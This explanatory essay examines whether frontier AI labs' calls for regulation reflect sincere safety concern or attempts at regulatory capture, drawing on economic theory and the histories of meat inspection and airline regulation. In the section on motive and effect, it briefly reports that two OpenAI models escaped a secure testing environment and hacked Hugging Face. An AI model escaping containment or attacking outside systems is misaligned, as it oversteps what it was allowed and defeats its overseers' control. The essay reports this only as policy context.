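# When AI labs ask to be regulated: self-binding support versus entrenching incumbents

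## What is a safety lab being asked to prove, and what is it accused of?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Several of them have warned that their technology could cause catastrophes, and some have asked governments for laws to control it. Some people take such a request as evidence that a lab is sincere about the danger, because binding rules would make it give up something real. Others see a bid for market power, because the rules would burden the lab's rivals more than the lab itself. Legislators depend on the labs for much of their technical advice, so they have to decide how much to trust that advice.

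In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that US law should require outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance.

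The accusation was by then eight months old. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Pietsch (2025) reported that he also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks has since left that job but keeps several advisory roles in government. Fortune (2026) noted that he had made the charge repeatedly. When he first made it, Anthropic was backing laws that only require companies to disclose information. He later made much the same charge about a proposal under which the government could stop Anthropic from selling a product.

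### The instruments in dispute

Much of the quarrel goes wrong because "regulation" covers several quite different tools.

*Licensing* means that nobody may train or release a model without prior government permission. The United States has no such rule for AI. The Hoover Institution points out that the executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators, expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. *Mandatory testing* is a legal duty to have models evaluated for specified dangers, with or without a power to block release. Amodei wants that power included, which brings his proposal close to licensing, like the certificate an airliner needs before it carries passengers.

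A *transparency law* requires developers to publish their safety policies and test results and to report incidents. One example is California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It applies to AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, which must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Liability* makes the developer pay for harm after it has happened. Some scholars would rely almost entirely on liability and other general law. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that long-standing rules on injury, contract and fraud already apply to AI, and that statutes written for one new technology tend to entrench incumbents.

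A *coverage threshold* is the level of training compute, revenue or spending above which a rule applies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed tying it to a developer's total yearly spending on AI research, or to its total compute, so that the law regulates the company as a whole. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a companion page to Amodei's essay, proposes rules that would reach only models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, from developers that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. *Preemption* occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A lab that backs a weak federal law with broad preemption may therefore end up with fewer duties than it had before. Anthropic says it would accept preemption only by a federal law at least as strong as its own framework.

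### The case for asking labs to back binding law

Safety labs are asked for proof because a company that calls AI dangerous and builds it anyway owes some explanation. The usual one is that others would build it regardless, and that a careful company at the frontier, unlike a careful outsider, can study the riskiest systems directly, set habits that competitors copy, and talk to legislators with the authority of a company that has built the models. Some people who put a high probability on catastrophe have taken jobs at frontier labs partly for this reason. But if influence over law is part of a lab's defence, the lab has to use that influence to support binding laws that also apply to itself, and it loses that part of its defence if it lobbies to weaken the rules.

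Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, described this condition as a plan that people at the company had once shared. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the idea as of 2022 was for labs to evaluate the long-term risks and voluntarily commit to certain responses when models crossed dangerous thresholds. Legislators would then use those commitments as a template. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the most powerful models, he called it "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. Anthropic, which had mixed feelings about the bill, drew similar complaints from people in the AI safety community. Amodei seems to accept some version of the test. He presents the June 2026 proposals as first steps "to signal our seriousness" and promises to put substantial money behind them.

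A lab can oppose a particular bill in good faith. Amodei explains his doubts about SB 1047 by the difficulty of writing rules for dangers nobody has yet seen clearly. He writes that Anthropic met this problem in its own voluntary safety policy, and that when a list of requirements is rigid, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. This is plausible, but any company could give the same excuse for opposing any early law, so it is weak evidence of good faith without a record of what the company supported later.

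The proof should be a law rather than a promise, because a promise lasts only as long as management wants it to, and competition wears it down. Lawfare describes a "race to the bottom on safety" among the labs, in which a company that delays a model for further testing loses customers, and later perhaps investors, to one that doesn't. A statute holds rivals to the same delay. The proposal therefore concerns *self-binding regulation*, meaning a rule that makes its backer give up something it would otherwise keep, and that the backer cannot later waive. If a lab already publishes its safety policy, a legal duty to publish adds little burden today, but the lab can no longer choose to stop.

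A lab's support for rules that bind every lab is not evidence of whether its motives are sincere or cynical. A sincere lab wants its competitors bound because its own restraint would otherwise achieve little, but a cynical lab wants them bound too.

Others reject the whole exercise because of how labs are funded, not because they dislike regulation. They argue that training a frontier model takes sums that only investors and large cloud companies can supply, and these funders want a return. If a lab let safety get in the way of that return, the money would move to a lab that didn't. The companies that stay at the frontier are therefore those that act to maximise profit, whatever their staff believe. Such companies are likely to fight costly rules and, where rules look unavoidable, to push for ones they can easily meet. They can do this without anyone lying. Kokotajlo told Goldman that incentives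 shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a lab, so each company concludes that humanity gains if it wins the race. On this view, a lab's policy team is a lobbying office, and legislators should write rules without starting from the labs' proposals.

This is a strong warning about whom to trust, but it is probably too strong as a prediction. It implies that no frontier lab will ever back a rule that costs it serious money, and one clear case would refute that. Amodei himself partly agrees with the critics, writing that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

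### The counter-charge

Sacks renewed his attack in August 2026, and *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) outlines his argument. Sacks claims that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and that the rules then eliminate competition from startups and from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. He says a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Models would wait for approval, he argues, while China carried on without the same constraints.

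This rests on a view about power that deserves consideration as a safety argument in its own right. Sacks wrote that frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize". If the main danger is that a few companies and officials will control the technology, then a rule that reduces the number of competitors makes the world less safe, even if all its supporters meant well.

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, also argues that regulation would favor large AI companies. He says that only rich companies can afford independent testing, and that as compliance grows more complicated, Anthropic can hire people to handle it while a ten-person startup cannot. He adds that if open models are restricted, the small firms that relied on them will have to rent access from a company such as Anthropic. Miller compares this to brand-name drug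 makers designing the approval process for generic drugs and making it so onerous that no generic reaches the market.

In a long post on X that August, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow the frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies below its revenue threshold, and that the testing Anthropic has urged the federal government to adopt is more rigorous for frontier models than for less advanced ones. This mostly answers the concern about the ten-person startup, which would fall far below any threshold in Anthropic's framework.

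The exemption does less for a company about to cross the revenue threshold. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, from the personal newsletter Tech Trenches, attacks a similar exemption proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. It argues that the exemption is "real only until the startup succeeds", after which the newcomer must take an exam that the incumbents helped design. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. A challenger just over a $500 million threshold would have less than a hundredth of that revenue but face the same category of duties. The counter-charge is therefore more serious for mid-sized challengers than for Miller's startup.

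### Strict and loose capture

Whether any of this amounts to regulatory capture depends on the definition. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), reserve the term for regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently turns away from the public interest and towards its own. Under that definition, an accuser must show both the intent and the harm to the public. Used more loosely, the term covers any rule that an incumbent likes or can bear more easily than others can. Amodei complains of a Silicon Valley "shorthand" that equates regulation with capture. Miller's usage falls between the strict and loose ones. He requires that the rule protect incumbents instead of the public, but he sets Amodei's motives aside in making his case.

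The looser sense is better called *entrenching regulation*, meaning a rule that leaves established firms better placed against rivals or newcomers than they would be without it. A rule counts as entrenching regardless of why anyone wanted it or whether the public gains.

Kahn's reply to Sacks shows why the separation is useful. Big restaurant chains probably find hygiene and labour rules easier to meet than a family restaurant does, and the rules somewhat limit how many restaurants open. But San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with food safety law than without it. This is mild entrenchment without capture in the strict sense. The analogy is limited because losing one restaurant in ten would barely affect a city, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of serious competitors and losing one or two would change the market. Kahn shows that an entrenching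 rule can serve the public, but we would need evidence about a particular AI rule to know whether it does.

Sacks still has much to prove under the strict standard. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal was not a law when he renewed the charge, so it could at most be an attempt at capture. He would also need evidence that Anthropic sought the advantage, not just that it might receive one.

### Motive and effect

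Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 as a bill governing powerful systems from developers "like Anthropic". OpenAI lobbied against the bill, but in August 2026 it asked the state to tighten the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen cybersecurity. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a secure testing environment and hacked the open-source AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect firms like OpenAI from competition, but may still be necessary.

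| | The rule binds its backer | The rule entrenches its backer |
|---|---|---|
| The backer wants safety | A lab worried about its own models endorses a disclosure law it can't later waive: Anthropic on SB 53, if one takes its reasons at face value | A restaurant chain that wants clean kitchens supports hygiene rules it can meet more cheaply than a family restaurant, adapting Kahn |
| The backer wants advantage | A lab asks for costly monitoring to repair its standing after a security failure: one possible reading of OpenAI's request in Quiroz-Gutierrez | Brand-name drug makers design an approval process too expensive for generics: Miller's analogy in the Washington Examiner |

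The motives in the table are assumptions, since nobody outside a company can observe them. The columns also overlap, because a rule may burden its backer but burden a rival more.

A sincere lab can end up in the right-hand column without scheming. It has spent years building the evaluation teams and security systems it believes safety requires, so it asks that every developer have them. It has already paid for its own, while a newcomer would have to pay the full cost at once. Some sincere labs might knowingly accept this disadvantage to newcomers if they think fewer developers would mean less risk.

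A cynical lab can just as easily support a useful law. It may expect some law to pass anyway, or it may need to win back regulators and investors. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI may have to pay for closer monitoring regardless, in which case it does better if its competitors have to pay too. That would be a selfish reason to support a monitoring rule, but the rule would work just as well and might catch the next escape early. Legislators therefore can't decide whether to pass a bill just by establishing whether the lab supporting it is sincere or self-interested.

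Concern for small companies is open to the same suspicion as concern for safety. In 2025, when OpenAI wanted fewer state requirements, it wrote to California's governor about the burden on startups: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot".

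## Why would a company want its own industry regulated?

Dickinson cites the economist George Stigler's conclusion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation, which then works mainly to their advantage. This reverses the common picture of regulation as something governments impose and companies resist. In Stigler's account, companies offer votes and campaign money in exchange for government help with things the industry can't do for itself, such as keeping newcomers out or fixing prices.

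The public tends to lose contests over regulation because each person has so little at stake, as Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule lets three companies take an extra $300 million a year from 100 million customers. Each company gains $100 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while each customer loses $3, too little to justify the time it takes to read the bill. Frontier labs fit this pattern well because they are few and have many customers. The startups that a bad rule would prevent don't exist yet, so they can't lobby against it.

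But good organisation helps an industry block a law as much as obtain one. Stigler's theory suggests that the labs will often get their way. It doesn't by itself explain why a particular lab would prefer a rule to no rule.

### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman offered one explanation in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the market price rises by more than its cost per unit does. This can happen when the measure raises competitors' costs even more, so they charge more or sell less.

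Suppose a lab and its rivals all charge $10 for a unit of model use that costs each of them $8 to provide. A testing rule then adds $1 to the lab's unit cost and $3 to its rivals'. The rivals pass on part of their increase, and the price settles at $12. The lab's profit per unit rises from $2 to $3, while its rivals' falls to $1. If the lab sold 100 units before the rule, its total profit rises from $200 to $300 at the same volume, and it comes out ahead as long as it sells at least 67. Customers pay $2 more per unit.

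A regulation can help a lab against its competitors without bankrupting any of them, and the lab doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. The lab can benefit even if the rule raises its own costs, so "It will cost us too" may be true but is a poor answer to the charge of self-interest.

A company gains most from backing a rule it already follows, because complying costs it nothing extra. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed policy experts about the industry's influence in Washington. A former congressional staffer told them that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that they avoid new compliance spending and competitors have to meet the same standard.

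The argument depends on the price rising, which is doubtful in AI. If a foreign developer or a free open-weight model isn't covered by the rule and keeps the price at $10, the rule the lab lobbied for cuts its margin from $2 to $1. A lab with this motive should want few exemptions, yet SB 53 and Anthropic's framework both exempt smaller developers.

Testing is also mostly a fixed cost. A developer pays it once per model, however many people use the model, so it doesn't raise the price in the way the example assumes. It can still help incumbents by keeping some competitors out. How much difference this makes depends on the existing barriers to entry. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that these are high at the frontier, where training costs a great deal, serving another customer costs very little, and the market tends towards a natural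 monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone most cheaply. An economist at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that the idea of building regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply" to billion-dollar training runs.

That seems right for a newcomer with no money and less right for a company just behind the leaders. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, and a fixed cost can determine which companies survive it. They also warned regulators to watch for lobbying meant to deter entry, even in a market that is already hard to enter.

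### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described another way self-interest can lead people to support a public-spirited rule. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' reason in public while taking the bootleggers' money, and the two groups never had to meet.

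In Yandle's story, whether Baptists and bootleggers both support a law depends on its details. A ban on Sunday sales suited both groups. A serious campaign against illegal sellers would have pleased the Baptists just as much but lost the bootleggers' support.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which would make companies that profit from the rules the bootleggers. The comparison is imperfect because a frontier lab may employ both. Its safety researchers may believe in a policy proposal that its finance department likes for other reasons. A think-tank leader told Wei and colleagues that some companies may support regulation sincerely, but that actors with more selfish goals can co-opt their positions, by accident or on purpose.

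People who support a regulation on principle can be right even when some of their allies stand to profit from it, and some opponents of regulation stand to profit too. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that lobbying for and against regulation deserves the same scepticism, and points out that OpenAI lobbied to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" class of the EU's AI law.

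### Motives that need no victim

A company may want a rule for reasons other than hurting a competitor, such as fear of a harsher rule. If it sees a 30% chance of a ban that would cost it $100 million, its expected loss is $30 million. A moderate law that costs it $10 million and cuts the chance of a ban to 5% lowers the expected total to $15 million, so the company should back that law early.

In December 2018, Microsoft published a list of what a law on facial recognition should contain: full documentation, independent testing, human review of consequential decisions, and guarantees against unlawful discrimination. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted the technology halted until it met stringent conditions. When Washington State took up a bill, according to *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, Amazon tried to loosen the restrictions, while Microsoft's aims included removing a ban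 from consideration. The article raises the suspicion of regulatory capture. Whether the public lost depends on what would have passed otherwise, because Microsoft's list is much weaker than a ban but much stronger than no law.

Another motive is to have one law instead of many. Dickinson gives examples of existing rules: Colorado passed a law in 2024 that requires developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, Illinois prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions, and New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools. A company that sells the same model everywhere must track all of these and either meet the strictest or maintain several versions. A single federal law would spare it and its smaller competitors that work. Another expert in Wei and colleagues' study, from a US think tank, said companies want "regulatory certainty" for its own sake. Whether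 a single law serves the public depends on how strict it is.

Companies may also want regulation because it helps them sell. A hospital considering an AI system can't easily check whether it is safe, so it doubts every vendor's assurances, including the honest ones. A government-backed test would let careful vendors stand out. It would also protect them from careless competitors, since one company's accident can frighten every company's customers. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a British survey in which 72% of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. Such answers may not predict what people buy, but companies selling AI would probably still take note of them.

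A company may also want regulation because it can make liability more predictable. Without a specific statute, a developer whose model contributes to a disaster has to wait for a court to decide what reasonable care would have been. A statute can settle that in advance. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers could choose to submit to private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. These bodies would check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. In return, developers would get protection from injury claims over their customers' misuse of the models.

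The danger in such a bargain is that liability may already give companies a reason to invest in safety. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers underinvest in safety partly because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. Liability makes them bear some of it. If the standard in the statute is laxer than what a court would have demanded, the company gets immunity while taking less care.

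Finally, a lab may want rules that fall mostly on its customers. A policy executive at a European think tank described to Wei and colleagues an outcome in which the law takes duties away from the developers of general-purpose models and leaves them with the firms that deploy those models. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses game theory to study the incentives of one company that builds a base model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this analysis, a poorly designed minimum standard for the second company can make the final product less safe, because the first company relies on the second's legal duty and puts less effort into safety. Better-designed rules improved safety and left both companies better off. A lab could therefore sincerely ask for well-designed rules, but it might also accept poorly designed ones that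 let it do less safety work itself.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Safety-minded labs say they want regulation because competition stops them from being as careful as they would like. Economists would call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that both dislike. In the table, two labs each decide whether to be cautious or to rush. The numbers are invented, and a higher one is better for the lab concerned.

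| | Lab B is cautious | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A rushes | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by rushing whether B is cautious (4 instead of 3) or rushes (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both rush and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were cautious. If a law takes 2 points from any lab that rushes, a lab that rushes alone gets 2, and labs that both rush get minus 1 each. Caution is then the better choice whatever the other lab does, so both are cautious and get 3. Each lab should therefore welcome a penalty on its own conduct, provided the other faces it too.

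A lab that is truly frightened of its technology might hate to win by rushing, and value that outcome at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to be cautious if its rival is, and would rush only if it expected the rival to rush. If both labs feel this way, a promise may be enough without a penalty, as long as each can check that the other is keeping it. But a lab can't see its rival's payoffs, so even a frightened lab has reason to ask for a law.

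The law has to cover everyone who matters. If a third lab can ignore it, the two that obey get the payoff of 0 that goes to whoever is cautious alone. Sacks raises a version of this problem when he complains that China would carry on without the same constraints, and it is a serious objection to any purely national rule.

Another remedy is to reward safe developers rather than penalize unsafe ones. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes work that models technology races using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy whatever succeeds. In that work, punishing unsafe developers sometimes slowed them down as intended and sometimes reduced innovation through over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewarding safe developers kept choices safe and could speed up development. Ball's liability protection for labs that accept oversight is such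 a reward.

The table counts only what the labs receive and leaves out the public. Kolt's argument about social cost applies even to a lab with no competitors. Labs that escape the race would choose the amount of caution that suits them, which is likely to be less than the public would choose. Vipra and Korinek are a little more hopeful about a market with few firms, where producers might take more account of safety risks and feel less pressure to deploy quickly. If so, a lab that is sincere about safety could want the market concentration that its critics accuse it of seeking.

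### The same statement from different motives

A chief executive who says that government should require safety tests for the most powerful models could have any of several motives. The lab may be caught in the prisoner's dilemma, its rivals may have to pay three times as much as it would for the tests, or it may fear a ban or want government approval to show to hospitals. A lab that wants a liability shield or a single federal law might add that as a condition, but it could also leave it for the negotiations. According to Wei and colleagues, companies that support AI regulation in public are often much less supportive in private.

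A lab's request to be regulated is weak evidence of its motives if nearly every lab would make it. If sincere labs would ask nine times in ten and cynical labs eight times in ten, someone who started at even odds should become only about 53% confident that a lab that asks is sincere. The request is also weak evidence of cynicism. *Regulatory Capture*, a post in the newsletter Hardcore Software, nevertheless treats it as proof, holding that a well-placed company that begs for regulation is attempting capture even if it seems to be serving the industry. JD Vance, the US vice president, made a more careful point at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the people or the incumbent (Harrison 2025, *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect*). Officials can investigate a rule's effects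 without knowing the company's motives.

### How the labs exert influence

Public statements are also a small part of how companies shape policy. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

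| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research and supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts about their systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
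| Media capture | Shape press coverage that reaches policymakers | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or prestige such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |

These figures count how many interviews raised a channel, not how much each channel changes a law, and a list shown in advance may have prompted some of the answers. Still, the first row is awkward for safety-minded labs. One interviewee said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Kokotajlo remembered a very similar plan at OpenAI, in which the labs' own commitments would be the template for law. To outsiders, what the lab saw as a way to get good laws looked like the industry drafting its own. Wei and colleagues add that such agenda-setting isn't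 always harmful.

Most of the experts worried that regulation would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One of the doubters reasoned that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully and so weren't trying to keep competitors out. That was a fair point in early 2024, but it is weaker now that Anthropic's revenue runs to tens of billions of dollars a year. Most interviewees also did not think that industry had captured American AI policy at that time.

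Metcalf is more worried about the rules that do pass. His paper *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), as summarised by Longterm Wiki, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, which he defines as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. The technical complexity, the high stakes and the small number of large firms all make capture easier. Captured safety rules could entrench incumbents and shut out smaller developers, and Metcalf finds the existing proposals for preventing this inadequate. His argument gives legislators a reason to examine safety bills closely, but it doesn't show that any particular bill has been captured.

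Later evidence on what companies do fits the interviewees' fears better than Metcalf's. Birhane and colleagues sorted methods of capture into 27 types and looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. All three are usually used to argue for less regulation. But news coverage is incomplete, and a company that quietly shaped a strict rule to suit itself would be less likely to appear in it.

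Technical safety work can serve the same purpose. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use evaluation frameworks, alignment techniques and privacy tools to influence the law, in addition to whatever those tools do for users. A lab can cite its own tests to argue that voluntary standards are enough. So a lab's safety research, like its support for a law, is consistent with more than one motive.

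*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the evidence cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This gives little support to the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least through public comments. It is also consistent with the earlier interviews, only one of which named information overload. Private meetings, which belong to the channel named in 13 of the 17 interviews, leave no comparable record.

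## What happened when earlier incumbents backed regulation?

Large companies in other industries have backed laws on their own products since the nineteenth century, and historians have had time to work out who gained from some of them. The best-known example is American meat inspection. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big packers had already wanted inspection for twenty years when Congress required it. In the usual account, Congress forced inspection on unwilling companies after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) exposed filthy packing plants in Chicago and the public stopped buying meat.

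### Meat inspection

The meatpackers originally backed regulation to protect their exports. Starting in 1879, European governments banned American pork for fear of disease, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. The packers needed a guarantee of safety that foreign governments would trust. An 1891 law gave the packers federal inspection at the taxpayer's expense, and by the end of 1892 six European countries had lifted their bans.

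Inspection cost packers money in the domestic market because they bore the loss when an inspector condemned a diseased animal. By 1904 inspectors covered 73% of the animals that the largest packers killed, but they missed most small packers, who could sell meat that an inspector would have destroyed. Thomas Wilson, who represented the Chicago packers before a House committee in 1906, said this gave small firms "a tremendous advantage". The big packers therefore wanted the law to cover all packers. Kolko called them "warm friends of regulation", especially when it affected their small competitors.

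Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, agrees that the big packers came out ahead but denies that they led the campaign. In 1884 they had lobbied against the creation of the Bureau of Animal Industry, the agency that later ran the inspections they valued. The first bill in 1906 came from Senator Albert Beveridge and would have required packers to pay for inspection and, according to Kolko, print dates on canned meat. The packers objected to both requirements, and their allies on the House Committee on Agriculture removed them. Newman describes this as defensive lobbying, in which a company reshapes a hostile bill to suit itself. In an earlier paper, described on Legal History Blog (2018), he counted the Chicago packers as one interest among many, alongside rival packers, cattlemen, railroads and local butchers. Some of those rivals had commercial reasons for wanting a law. Libecap (1991),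 in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, links the 1891 act partly to local slaughterhouses and farmers who feared the Chicago companies and their cheap refrigerated beef.

The dispute over who should pay for meat inspection affected which firms could stay in business. President Theodore Roosevelt wanted a fee of no more than eight cents per animal. In his message introducing *Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906), he warned that if inspection depended on public money, Congress could defeat the law by quietly underfunding it. Congress instead set aside a permanent $3 million a year, which addressed much of his concern but fixed the inspection budget. According to Newman, the Department of Agriculture denied inspectors to firms it considered too small to justify the expense, and a firm without an inspector had to stop selling across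 state lines. A fee would at least have let the number of inspectors grow with demand.

It is unclear how many small packers disappeared. Newman, relying on a trade journal, writes that the number of interstate packers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. But Farrington (1908), in *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*, reports that the number of inspected establishments rose from 163 to 708 in the law's first year, and Kolko reports that the number of companies in the industry as a whole grew by 52% between 1899 and 1909. Some of the gap may come from counting companies in one source and plants in another, and packers who lost their interstate trade could still sell within their own state. Even so, a fall to 300 is hard to reconcile with the other two figures.

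Judging by market share, the effect seems to have been milder. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, a period that includes huge wartime orders, and then fell to 58% by 1929. By then, refrigerated trucks had let slaughterhouses move closer to the farms, and grocery chains were buying directly from small packers. Whatever protection the law gave the big companies, they still lost market share when the technology changed.

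The 1906 law also benefited the public. Reynolds and Neill, two investigators Roosevelt sent to Chicago, saw workers shovel meat off filthy wooden floors and pack it into cans. The labels implied that the government had inspected the contents, though inspectors had looked only at the animal at slaughter. The law extended inspection to processing and to the cleanliness of the plants. Over its first seven years, inspectors condemned 148 million pounds of meat and meat products on reinspection, according to *Millions of Pounds of Meat Condemned*, a newspaper report of official figures.

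Newman doubts that this was worth the price. The Department of Agriculture's own investigators accused Sinclair of wilful misrepresentation, many scientists of the time held that cooking made diseased meat safe, and the industry estimated that the law added three to five cents a pound, about a quarter of the price. The point about cooking is weak, because Reynolds and Neill watched a man with unwashed hands prepare sausage that people would eat raw. The price estimate comes from companies with a reason to complain. The government spent only about four cents per *animal* in 1907, according to Farrington's figures, so nearly all of any increase must have come from rebuilding plants and throwing meat away. Some of that meat was thrown away needlessly, since a commission of doctors and veterinarians admitted that several rules could be looser without endangering anyone, but some of it was diseased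 and people would otherwise have eaten it.

Congress exempted farmers and retail butchers from federal inspection, and the law didn't cover meat that stayed within one state. This spared many small businesses but left their customers less protected. Farrington estimated that butchers killed 26 million animals without federal inspection in 1907. Indiana's board of health visited 327 slaughterhouses outside the federal system and found that only 23 met its sanitary standards. Farrington worked for the bureau and was arguing for more inspection, but the Indiana figures came from the state.

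Historians still disagree about how much weight to give the packers' interests. Bradley and Donway (2013), in *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko*, credit Kolko with overturning a simplistic story but call his evidence surprisingly weak. They also accused him of doctoring a quotation, but withdrew the charge after it proved false. A later critique at Econlib still accuses him of distorting historical evidence. Law and Libecap, writing about food and drug reform in the same period, find the capture explanation appealing but incomplete. Olmstead and Rhode (2004), in *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"*, examine the related problem of tuberculosis in cattle and conclude that regulation grew out of genuine concern for health. The 1906 act probably made meat cleaner and also helped the big packers, though nobody has established how much it helped them.

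### Airline routes

Critics of AI regulation have a clearer example in the airlines. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), the columnist Erick Erickson writes that airlines took control of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that regulated them, and that the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a national scheduled airline) in 40 years. He sees this as a precedent for what he thinks Anthropic is attempting.

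He is right about the 40 years, but Borenstein and Rose (2014) recount in *How Airline Markets Work . . . or Do They?* that the industry got its protection written into the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938. The airlines didn't have to take over an agency that Congress had set up to restrain them. During the Depression, airline executives and officials blamed "destructive" competition for the industry's troubles. The act gave the sixteen existing trunk carriers permanent rights to their routes, an arrangement known as *grandfathering*. A newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and an existing airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it wouldn't harm the competitor.

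By 1958 a single airline dominated 23 of the 100 busiest routes and two airlines dominated another 57. The effect on fares was easiest to see in California, where airlines that flew only within the state were outside the board's control. In 1965 Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 to fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The lowest fare from Boston to Washington, a route only 59 miles longer, was $24.65.

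Despite their protection, the airlines didn't make unusual profits. The board set the fares, so airlines competed for passengers by adding flights, which spread the same passengers across more planes. When the board raised fares to help the airlines, they added still more flights and their costs rose again. By the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full. So incumbents can win complete protection from newcomers and then waste most of the gain competing with one another, while customers still pay for the protection.

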